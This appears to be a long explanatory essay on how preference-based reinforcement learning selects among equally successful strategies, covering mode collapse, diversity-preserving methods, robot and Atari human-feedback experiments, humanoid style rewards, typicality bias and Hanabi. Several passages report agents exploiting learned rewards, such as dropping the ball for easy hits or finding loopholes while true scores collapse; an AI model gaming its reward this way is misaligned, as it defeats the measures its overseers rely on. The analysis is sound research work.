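Suppose a robot uses strategy A in 50% of attempts and B in 30%, and falls in the other 20%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for a fall. The average reward is then 0.8, so both strategies have an advantage of 0.2. The update is $0.5\times0.2=0.10$ for A and $0.3\times0.2=0.06$ for B. Both become more common as falls become rarer, but A grows faster. According to the equation, by the time the robot falls in only 1% of attempts, A has a share of 78% and B has 21%. At 0.1% falls, the shares are about 90% and 10%, though getting there takes roughly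 ten times as long. A pulls ahead only because it was more common at the start, since no evaluator preferred it at any point.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, which seems too strong. When every attempt succeeds, both advantages are zero and the equation predicts no drift. When only a few attempts fail, the drift is slow. Most of the drift happens while the agent is still learning the task, and a run that ends soon after may leave B with a sizeable share.

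They also think a KL penalty only slows the collapse, but the evidence is mixed. Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions with two separate regions of equal reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group's average. With any positive $\beta$, the policy kept both regions. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, however, penalties between 0.001 and 0.03 mostly failed to preserve both answers. One likely reason is that training estimates the penalty from the policy's own answers, so if the policy has stopped producing a 2, no sample can push its probability back up.

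A strategy can get a head start because it is easier to reach by chance. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. An agent choosing among all 42 paths at random would reach the first destination 83% of the time. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training, but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time. Similarly, a walking robot's gait could take over because many different random movements lead to it, even if it is no faster or better liked than the alternatives.

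Other training methods favour common strategies more strongly. In *self-distillation*, a copy of the model receives one of the model's correct answers as an example and acts as a teacher, scoring the model's other attempts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that even the best policy under this method can widen the gap between two equally correct answers. This happens because the teacher tends to give higher scores to attempts that resemble the example, which is usually a common answer. In their simulation with two rewarded regions, self-distillation settled on the region that the starting policy slightly favoured, at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

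### Telling the causes apart

A policy that uses only one strategy doesn't prove that evaluators preferred it. A trained robot might use strategy A in 95% of its attempts. If it already did so before preference training, evaluators may have had little to do with it. If the share grew from 50%, the cause could be their preference or the drift. Retraining with every choice between A and B reversed would help identify the cause. B should now dominate if the evaluators' preference was responsible, and A should dominate again if a head start was. A further run that rewards all successes equally would show how much drift occurs without any preference.

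Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, where they trained one agent towards each of two opposite preferences. They used *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game in which players start on a small island and leave it by one of three launch pads. A good player reaches a pad in about ten seconds. All three pads work equally well for leaving the island, but each sends the player to a different part of the main map, so the choice can matter in a real match.

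The first version of the agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play from the images on the screen. It reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 attempts and favoured the middle one, as human players did. The researchers then trained it on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad. Its success rate rose to 89%, and it used all three pads about equally often.

The researchers then fitted a reward model to comparisons between the agent's own runs. In these comparisons, the preferred pad ranked above the other two, any pad ranked above none, and a quicker run ranked above a slower one in the same category. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted more than 90% of new ones correctly. The agent then practised with the reward model's scores as its reward for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play. The researchers tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because they adjusted only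 the last part of the network.

The agent learned to go to the left pad consistently when that pad was preferred, but when the right pad was preferred, it got there in only about 40% of attempts after the same amount of training. The difference is explained by the starting policy. Players begin at one of four points, two of them on the right side of the island. Before preference training, only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right pad started from that side. The agent hardly ever went to the right pad from those two points, so training had almost no such runs to reinforce.

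The researchers solved this by adding a step before the practice stage, in which the agent imitated the 20% of its recorded runs that the reward model scored highest. With this step, each agent went almost exclusively to its preferred pad, and overall success rose to nearly 100%. Reversing the preference reversed the result, so neither the drift nor the starting policy can account for the final choice of pad. The starting policy did affect how hard it was to train the agent to make that choice.

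A program generated all these preferences, and it always favoured the chosen pad. The experiment therefore shows how completely a consistent preference can select among equally successful strategies. It provides no evidence about which strategies people choose or what a preference as mild as 60% would do in this game.

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong feature of the preferred runs. Of the successful runs to the right pad, 84% began at the same starting point. The accuracy of a simpler reward model, which could not use what the agent had learned about the game, fell to about 20% with more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to reward short runs from that starting point instead of runs to the right pad.

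### Keeping several strategies alive

Raising $\beta$ is the simplest way to preserve variety, but a strong penalty also preserves failures. Suppose the reference policy falls in 90% of attempts and divides the rest evenly between A and B. Evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time and prefer B to a fall 95% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the best policy uses A and B in a 60-40 ratio but still falls in 27% of attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, it almost never falls or uses B.

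GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this trade-off by changing the rewards of good behaviours only. Their method is called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the behaviours above it, MARA picks the one that the reference policy produces most often, called the anchor $z$, and gives every good behaviour $y$ the new reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(z)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}$$

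The rarer a behaviour was in the reference policy, the larger its bonus. In the formula for the best policy, the bonus cancels the reference probability, so all good behaviours become equally likely. Suppose A and B both count as good, with starting probabilities of 10% and 90% and rewards of 0.405 and 0. With $\beta=0.1$, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0, while A's reward falls to $0.1\times\ln 9$, about 0.22. The best policy then uses each half the time, whereas under the original rewards it would use A 86% of the time.

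MARA thus removes the evaluators' preference between A and B along with the effect of the starting policy. Nothing important is lost if they preferred A as a matter of taste, but the threshold discards useful information if A had a real advantage that the task measure didn't capture.

In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both about equally often while still answering in the correct format. The gains were less clear on open-ended questions. The better of two MARA versions gave an average of 4.62 functionally distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the model before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. By a separate measure, its answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's. They did score higher with a reward model not used in training, at 1.60 against 1.32. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring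 molecules than the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in structure.

Sinha and colleagues target the drift instead. Their *inverse probability scaling* divides each outcome's reward by its share of the current group of attempts. If 8 of 16 attempts end in A and 2 end in B, A's reward is multiplied by 2 and B's by 8. This cancels the advantage of being common. In their simplified setting, each outcome's share settles in proportion to its reward, so equal rewards lead to equal shares, and rewards of 1.5 and 1 lead to shares of 60% and 40%.

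They tested it on puzzles with many valid answers, measuring the share of those answers that a small language model found with a fixed number of attempts:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit a set of observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit a set of results | 10% | 61% |

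These large gains come from tasks where a program can check every answer and every valid answer earns the same reward. The method would be harder to use with a reward model. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry predictions, but it would greatly change the shares under inverse probability scaling. With scores of 0.405 and 0, B's share goes to zero, while with 10.405 and 10 the two strategies end up almost even. A developer would have to choose the zero point for the scores, and comparisons don't contain that information.

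The method also has to recognise when two attempts have the same outcome. This is easy with a finished puzzle, but no two attempts at a backflip are identical, so someone would first have to define which attempts count as the same strategy. Sinha and colleagues add that their frequency estimates become noisy with many possible outcomes, and that the method doesn't directly fit algorithms that learn from a separate network's estimates of future reward.

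Another approach is to reward variety explicitly. Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a language model find paths through a network in which each route ran through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits. They gave an attempt a bonus if it used categories that other attempts in its group had not. The model explored clearly more categories than it did with ordinary GRPO. Here too, the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a different strategy.

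## Elegant movement and visible progress in the robot and Atari experiments

Unlike the *Bleeding Edge* experiment, several earlier experiments with simulated robots and Atari games used human evaluators, and some produced elegant or natural movement. But an evaluator's preferences can also help an agent learn a task faster or teach it a different task, and most of these experiments don't separate those effects from the choice between equally successful strategies.

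### The backflip and its hand-written rival

Besides making the 900 comparisons for the backflip, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same robot, the one-legged Hopper. OpenAI reports that this function produced a backflip too, but one that was "a lot less elegant". The function, which OpenAI published, amounts to

$$r=\omega\,(1+0.3\,h+0.1\,p+0.05\,s)$$

- $\omega$ (called "backroll" in the code) is how fast the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second. It is negative if the torso rotates forwards.
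- $h$ ("height") is the height of the torso.
- $p$ ("vel_act") measures how hard the motors are working. It multiplies the command sent to each of the three motors by the speed of its joint, then adds the results.
- $s$ ("backslide") is how fast the robot moves backwards.

Because $\omega$ multiplies everything else, a robot that doesn't rotate gets no reward, however high it jumps. Adding up rotation speed over time gives the angle turned, so without the other terms a complete flip would get the same reward whether it was quick or slow. The terms in brackets increase the reward for turning while high up, working the motors hard and drifting backwards.

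When the torso is at 1.25 metres, roughly its standing height, the height term adds 0.375. Three joints that each turn at 5 radians per second under a full motor command of 1 together add 1.5, four times as much. The function has no term for a clean landing, a tidy posture or a pause between flips, so an ungainly flip is not very surprising.

This is weak evidence that comparisons generally produce more elegant movement than formulas do. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and then judged the two flips, so one robot had been trained on its judges' own preferences. They didn't measure elegance or ask outsiders to judge it. The two robots were also maximising different rewards, and a better formula might have produced a flip that looked just as good.

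Nor is it clear that the two flips were equally successful. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, tried both methods and counted backflips over eight seconds:

| Training | Backflips | Reward under the hand-written function |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written function | 2 | 19,860 |
| 350 human comparisons | 1 | 2,064 |
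| 350 human ratings of similarity to a video | 2 | 3,365 |

The comparisons did worse here, but this test used far fewer of them than OpenAI's experiment, and its stated goal was as many backflips as possible rather than one good one. The table also shows that the hand-written function depends heavily on things other than the number of flips, since two robots each performed two backflips and one scored nearly six times as high as the other. Gandhi and colleagues did not assess elegance, so their test neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's judgement about it.

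### Three effects of an evaluator's taste

Suppose that $G$ is a strategy's value on the task measure and $S$ is how much evaluators like the way it looks. If the reward model learns a mixture, $G+\lambda S$, then strategy B earns more than strategy A whenever

$$\lambda\,(S_B-S_A) > G_A-G_B$$

If A and B are equally successful, the right-hand side is zero, and any positive $\lambda$ favours the strategy that evaluators like better. The evaluators are then *choosing among winners*. If A is more successful but $\lambda$ is large, B can still earn more reward, in which case the evaluators have *changed the goal*.

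An evaluator's taste can also affect how an agent learns without affecting which strategy is best. A robot that can't walk yet learns little from a reward for distance, but an evaluator can prefer the clip in which it has at least stood up. Researchers call this way of rewarding progress *reward shaping*.

The three effects change the score in different ways, if at all. Choosing among equally successful strategies changes which one the agent uses but not its score. Rewarding progress raises the score or speeds up learning, and should matter less for an agent that explores well by itself. Changing the goal usually lowers the score, even though the agent is doing well by the evaluators' standard.

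### One leg or two

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) give the best example of human feedback selecting among equally successful strategies. They trained the two-legged Walker on the reward built into a standard set of robot tasks, and it learned to walk on one leg while still achieving the maximum score. When they trained a Walker from 200 human comparisons instead, it learned to walk on both legs.

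The Walker already had the maximum score, so the evaluators could not have improved it on that measure, and their preference between gaits must have come from something the score did not measure. Lee and colleagues call the one-legged walk an exploitation of the reward, which assumes that the task was to walk as people do. If the task was only to move forward upright, the one-legged walk was a legitimate solution, even though the designers disliked it.

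The experiment shares some weaknesses with the backflip experiment. The researchers acted as the evaluators and reported no score for the two-legged Walker alongside the result, so it probably succeeded, but this is not established. The comparisons also had to teach the robot to walk in the first place, because it received no other reward for the task.

Two features of PEBBLE may give evaluators' taste more influence. First, before any evaluator is involved, the agent explores by itself and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so evaluators have more varied strategies to choose between from the start. Second, the system mostly shows evaluators pairs for which the reward model's prediction is close to 50-50. Once the agent can do the task, many of these pairs may contain two successful attempts that differ mainly in style.

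Human comparisons don't inherently favour natural movement. Christiano and colleagues used 800 comparisons to teach the Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg, in less than an hour. Lee and colleagues used 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and could choose which leg it waved. They also trained agents to spin in either direction. In all these cases the researchers knew what they wanted to see, so the results don't show what an ordinary evaluator would choose if told only that the robot should walk.

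### Rewarding progress

The four-legged Ant earned more true reward after learning from 700 human comparisons than from 700 comparisons labeled by a program, even though the program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to their instructions, which told people to put standing upright ahead of speed. An Ant on its back can't get far, so the preference for upright clips taught it to stay on its feet, which it needed to do before it could run. The true reward already included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

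On the robot tasks other than the Ant, human comparisons were at best as efficient as the program's labels and at worst half as efficient. The human result for the Ant comes from a single run, while the program's is an average of five.

Rewarding progress doesn't require human taste, either. With 1,400 labels from the program, agents did slightly better on average than agents trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. So the evaluators' taste is only one possible explanation when an agent trained on human comparisons beats one trained on the true reward.

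The Atari experiments covered seven games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, contractors played for five minutes to learn it, then made 5,500 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. The researchers blacked out the score so that the agent could not read its reward off the screen, and used the hidden score to measure how well the agent played. They also hid the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. As in the robot tasks, they also trained agents on the score itself and on labels that a program generated from the score. They did only one run per game with human comparisons, so luck may explain some of the differences.

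With 3,300 labels from the program, agents roughly matched those trained on the score in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they came close but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but never caught up. In most games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the same number of the program's labels, or slightly worse. Often they did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer of the program's labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work.

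In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. If so, many pairs were apparent ties, in which one clip was better but the evaluator couldn't tell which.

In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to overtake other cars. The agent, using the A3C learning algorithm, rarely did this by chance, so it had almost no successes to learn from. The program's labels didn't solve the problem. But human evaluators tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the score.

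The evaluators may have done this by breaking ties. In games where points are rare, a program that compares clips only by score often rates two clips equal because neither contains any points. A person watching the same clips can prefer the one in which the car is catching up. Knox and colleagues' regret model predicts this kind of choice, since the car that is catching up is in a better position when the clip ends. The preference therefore leads the agent towards a higher score later, even though the two clips have the same score.

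A later experiment suggests that the evaluators had mainly made up for a weakness in the learning algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, replaced A3C with another algorithm, DQN. Both columns below show approximate scores for agents trained on a program's labels:

| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
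| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

In Enduro, A3C scored zero and DQN scored 1,600, both without human feedback. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that their human-trained agent did about as well as DQN. The evaluators had helped an agent that explored poorly reach a level that a better explorer could reach by learning from the game score alone.

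### When evaluators teach a different game

Christiano and colleagues also deliberately changed the goal of Enduro from overtaking other cars to staying level with them. They made about 1,300 comparisons themselves, favouring clips in which the car kept level. The agent learned to stay almost exactly level for much of an episode, although changes in the background confused it.

Ibarz and colleagues found that evaluators can also change the goal unintentionally. They used nine games, dropping Space Invaders and adding Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. The agents first imitated an expert player, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons made either by contractors or by a program that followed the score. Human comparisons led to better play than the program's only in BeamRider, probably because the contractors rewarded progress.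 They led to clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and to similar play in the other five games.

To find out why, the researchers checked whether the reward model's predictions rose and fell with the actual score. In the three games where human comparisons did worse, the predictions didn't follow the score. In Pong and Breakout, the player keeps a ball in play with a paddle, and the evaluators had valued hitting the ball more than scoring. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for a hit and takes away 0.5 for a drop. An agent that drops a difficult ball and hits the next one then gains 0.5, and can do so repeatedly.

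Rewarding progress need not have this effect. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ is any measure of how promising a situation is, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. With no discounting ($\gamma=1$), the bonuses along a path add up to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start, so a car that catches up and then falls back gains nothing overall.

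Evaluators prefer a clip that shows a hit and don't penalize the agent for having dropped the ball earlier. The instruction in both studies to judge only what happens in the clip makes this more likely.

In Montezuma's Revenge, evaluators marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying. Most people would find this preference reasonable, but it discouraged the risks the agent had to take to score, and the agent became passive. Labelling errors also contributed to the poor result. Contractors labelled between 5% and 10% of pairs wrongly, and tests with artificial errors showed that this game was unusually sensitive to such mistakes.

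Evaluators also tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. As in Enduro, the evaluators rewarded visible progress, but here the agent could collect the reward without getting any further.

In Breakout, human examples may have kept agents from finding a better strategy. Scores depended heavily on whether an agent learned to knock a tunnel through the wall of blocks and send the ball behind it. The expert never did this in the demonstrations, which averaged only 38 points. In one version of the experiment, the system automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early attempts, which improved performance in the games that needed the most exploration but reduced it in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues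 attribute the drop to the lack of tunnelling in the demonstrations, though Breakout results varied a lot from run to run.

Comparisons can distort a goal even when a program makes them and always picks the higher-scoring clip. In Seaquest, an agent trained on such comparisons scored about 500, while the same algorithm scored 12,400 with direct access to the score. One reason is that comparisons record which clip scored higher but not by how much, so the reward model undervalued rescuing divers compared with shooting enemies. Another is that the researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent, which weakened the penalty for running out of air.

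Continued feedback helped to limit such errors. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on a finished reward model without further comparisons, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their actual scores collapsed. Evaluators who kept making comparisons could mark down such behaviour once it became common.

### How robots learn natural movement now

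Researchers now mostly get natural movement from recordings of people. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes imitating motion-capture data as a dominant approach, limited by the amount and variety of available data. Some researchers still train robots on comparisons, but without human evaluators. *MAPL* (2026), for example, uses pretrained models to score how well a robot follows a commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves.

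The underlying problem is the same as with the Walker. A robot that earns reward only for following commands and keeping its balance often ends up with a stiff, lopsided gait. Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Style Matching*, add a separate reward for style:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{style}}$$

They first train a network on recordings of human walking. The network predicts 17 joint angles for a person's upper body and features of the gait, such as step length, from how the legs have been moving and where the robot should go. The style reward increases as the robot gets closer to these predictions. The weight $\lambda$ stays at zero until the robot can keep its balance, then gradually increases. The finished robot doesn't need the prediction network.

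They compared this method with two others on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, giving each the same amount of training. One used only the task reward. The other rewarded the robot for following a recorded human motion moment by moment. In simulation, the results were:

| Training | Distance from human upper-body motion | Falls when pushed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.41 | 4.1% | about 0.9 s |
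| Task reward and predicted style | 0.31 | 4.4% | about 0.9 s |
| Task reward and a recorded motion | lowest of the three | 21.5% | 1.8 s |

The predicted style made the upper body about eight times closer to human motion, with almost no change in falls or recovery time. All three robots followed speed commands about equally well. These results are better evidence of selection among equally successful strategies than those from the two-legged Walker, because Nedelchev and colleagues measured success for each kind of training. The robot that followed a recording looked the most human but fell about five times as often. A robot that has just been pushed may need to throw out a leg or an arm, but training on the recording rewards it for returning to an ordinary walking pose.

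Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, report a similar balance for two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot and for the G1. They recorded about three hours of human movement, trained a policy to reproduce it, and then trained that policy further on two tasks at once. Half the simulated robots earned reward for matching the recordings, and half for obeying arbitrary commands about speed and direction. The resulting robot was about as accurate and as hard to knock over as one trained without human data. It took slightly longer to reach high speeds, and it made its largest errors in movements that were rare in the recordings, such as fast diagonal walking. It did better at very low speeds, probably because the recordings included slow, shuffling steps that are hard to discover from the task reward alone. Here too, human examples shaped the robot's style and also helped it learn.

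Zhang and colleagues then varied the balance between imitation and commands. More imitation made the movement more human but less accurate. The torso wobbled and the arms swung unnaturally when there was no imitation at this stage. With imitation alone, the robot fell over when told to step sideways, which people had seldom done in the recordings.

The best weight for style also depends on the movement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid with an *adversarial motion prior*. A second network learns to tell the robot's movements from recorded human ones, and the robot earns a style reward for movements that the network takes for human. The total reward is

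$$r=(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{style}}+\beta\,r_{\text{task}}$$

For walking, $\beta$ is 0.8 and the style reward is at most 0.3, so style contributes at most $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ at each step. Perfect style can therefore offset a loss of at most $0.06/0.8=0.075$ in the task reward. For goose-stepping, where the straight-legged style is part of the goal, this limit is about 0.26. Wu and colleagues turn the style reward off for running and jumping because these movements need larger and faster motions than the recordings contain, which the style reward would penalise. Applying the style reward selectively gave better results on all five gaits than using it throughout.

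Developers can also let users adjust a robot's style after training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, trained a simulated G1 with a fixed task reward and five adjustable style rewards, for energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. In one software system, adding all the rewards into one number before training gave a task reward of 0.76, compared with 0.39 to 0.41 for three methods that kept the rewards separate for longer. Fall rates were similar, between 7.4% and 8.4%. In a second system, the task reward was about 0.86 or 0.87 with every method. The main comparisons don't include a robot trained without style rewards, so they don't show how much the style rewards reduced performance overall.

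A developer can see how much weight a separate style reward has and reduce it if performance suffers, which is much harder with a reward model trained on human comparisons. But the newer methods, from Nedelchev et al. and Zhang et al., measure naturalness by how closely a robot's motion matches recordings of people, instead of asking people which gait looks better. This assumes that people would prefer the most human-like movement.

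## Familiar and human-like strategies

An evaluator who picks the gait that people use might pick it because she has seen it thousands of times, or because she can tell what the robot will do next. Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- A strategy is *familiar* if the evaluator has seen it often.
- It is *human-like* if a person would do it.
- It is *conventional* if the other people or agents involved expect it.

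Conventional, familiar and human-like strategies are usually the same, but not always. Driving on the left is conventional in Britain and unfamiliar to a visitor from France, but it is as human-like as driving on the right. Printed letters are familiar to every reader, yet nobody's handwriting looks like them. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on 3,142 letters that people had traced on a touchscreen. They then asked 21 other people to rate its writing from 0 (the original font) to 100 (human writing), and the average was 71.5. The participants rated how human the writing looked rather than which writing they preferred, and someone who needs a readable label might well prefer the font.

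Evaluators who prefer familiar, human-like or conventional behaviour would respond differently to a new strategy. An evaluator who likes familiar behaviour may come to like an odd gait after watching it long enough, while one who likes human-like behaviour will not. A preference for conventional behaviour should matter most when the evaluator has to act alongside the agent.

### Typical answers to the same question

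The most direct measurement of typicality bias comes from chatbot answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

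To measure how typical an answer was, they used two *base models*, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives a high probability to wording that resembles a lot of existing text. For each answer, they computed the log-likelihood per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. They then assumed that people's ratings reflect a reward of the form

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

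Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the weight that people give to typicality. If people had no bias toward typical answers, $\alpha$ would be zero. The fitted value was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with the other.

Suppose two answers are equally correct, but the tokens of one are on average twice as probable. Its log-likelihood per token is higher by $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and multiplying this by 0.57 gives a reward gap of 0.395. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the more typical answer about 60% of the time, as often as they chose the tidy backflip in the earlier example.

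This is good evidence that people favour typical answers among those they rate equally correct, but weaker evidence that they do so among answers that are equally good. A correct answer can still be disorganised or incomplete, and disorganised answers probably contain more surprising wording. The equation also omits length, although people often prefer longer answers and text tends to become easier to predict as it goes on. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a sensible response to differences the correctness rating left out.

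A preference for typical text differs from a preference for human-like text. People often choose words to which a language model assigns low probability, so the most predictable answer may be one that few people would write.

### How the bias sharpens a policy

Zhang and colleagues combine their reward with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. The typicality term contributes

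$$e^{\alpha\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Multiplying this by the reference probability that was already in the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Among equally good answers, the last factor is also the same, so the best policy raises each reference probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\alpha$ is zero, $\gamma$ is 1 and nothing changes. Any positive $\alpha$ shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

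The table shows what happens to three equally good answers that the reference policy gives 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if $\alpha$ is 0.57:

| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Most typical answer | Second | Least typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.57 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 3.85 | 86% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

A general preference for typical answers is enough to favour whatever the reference policy already does most often, even if no evaluator has an opinion about any of these answers in particular.

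These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the log-likelihood *per token*, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the *whole answer*, summed over its tokens. If two equally good 200-token answers differ in log-likelihood by 0.1 per token, the per-token reward gap is 0.057, and with $\beta=0.1$ training multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by $e^{0.57}$, or about 1.8. Using the whole answer's log-likelihood instead raises the gap to 11.4 and the multiplier to more than $10^{49}$. The fitted weight supports only the first calculation. The table would apply to single-token answers if people judged them as they judged the long answers in HelpSteer.

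### Whether the bias causes mode collapse

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but the case for this claim is weaker than the case that the bias exists.

Part of their evidence comes from a prompting method. A trained model keeps answering California or Texas when asked to name a US state, but if it is asked for several answers with a probability for each, it gives a distribution close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, this kind of prompt made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Preference training evidently hadn't erased the less typical answers, but the prompt could work just as well if something else had caused the collapse.

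If evaluators' taste is the main cause, a model's writing should narrow during preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, checked when writing narrows in two families of small language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had each model write very short stories after each stage of training and measured how surprising the stories were to a base model from the other family. Most of the change came before preference training, when the models were learning to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, surprise per token had fallen by 24.9% for Zephyr and 9.2% for OLMo-2. After preference training, the total falls were 24.0% and 7.0%, so the stories had become slightly less predictable.

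Preference training had some effect. The stories became more familiar to each family's fully trained model at every stage up to and including preference training, so the models seem to have moved further towards a style of their own. But for these two families, imitation accounts for more of the general loss of surprise than preferences do.

The same experiment tested whether training shifts models toward favoring predictable writing when they act as evaluators, which matters because developers now get many preference labels from models. Nik Khah and Bahreini detected no such shift, and put an upper bound on it of about 5 percentage points for pairs of stories that differed widely in predictability.

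Mode collapse isn't universal. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers from a model match, compared with two answers from different people. On opinion surveys, three of four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, the ratio of similarity between model solutions to similarity between human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than human programmers. Training the models to imitate a larger set of human answers moved the ratio towards 1 from both directions. But Skobelev and colleagues accept that collecting more comparisons would not remove a bias in preference data, because it would only make the estimate of that bias more accurate.

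### A game that depends on conventions

An evaluator can only like or dislike the wording of a chatbot's answer, but an unfamiliar strategy in a cooperative game can also keep the evaluator from playing well. Researchers often study this effect with Hanabi, a card game in which all the players share one score.

In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build five piles, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint. A hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, and no other communication is allowed. The team starts with eight hint tokens and regains one with each discard. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and the highest possible score is 25.

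Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) reports that people commonly use a hint that singles out one card to mean that the partner should play it. This works only if both players know the convention.

Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves invent conventions that other partners cannot guess. One such agent, SAD, averages 24.0 points with a copy of itself but only 3.0 with partners it has not trained with. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) also found that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together.

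### Two partners with similar scores

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners for human players. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method designed to discourage private conventions so that it could cooperate with strangers. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play and score better with it.

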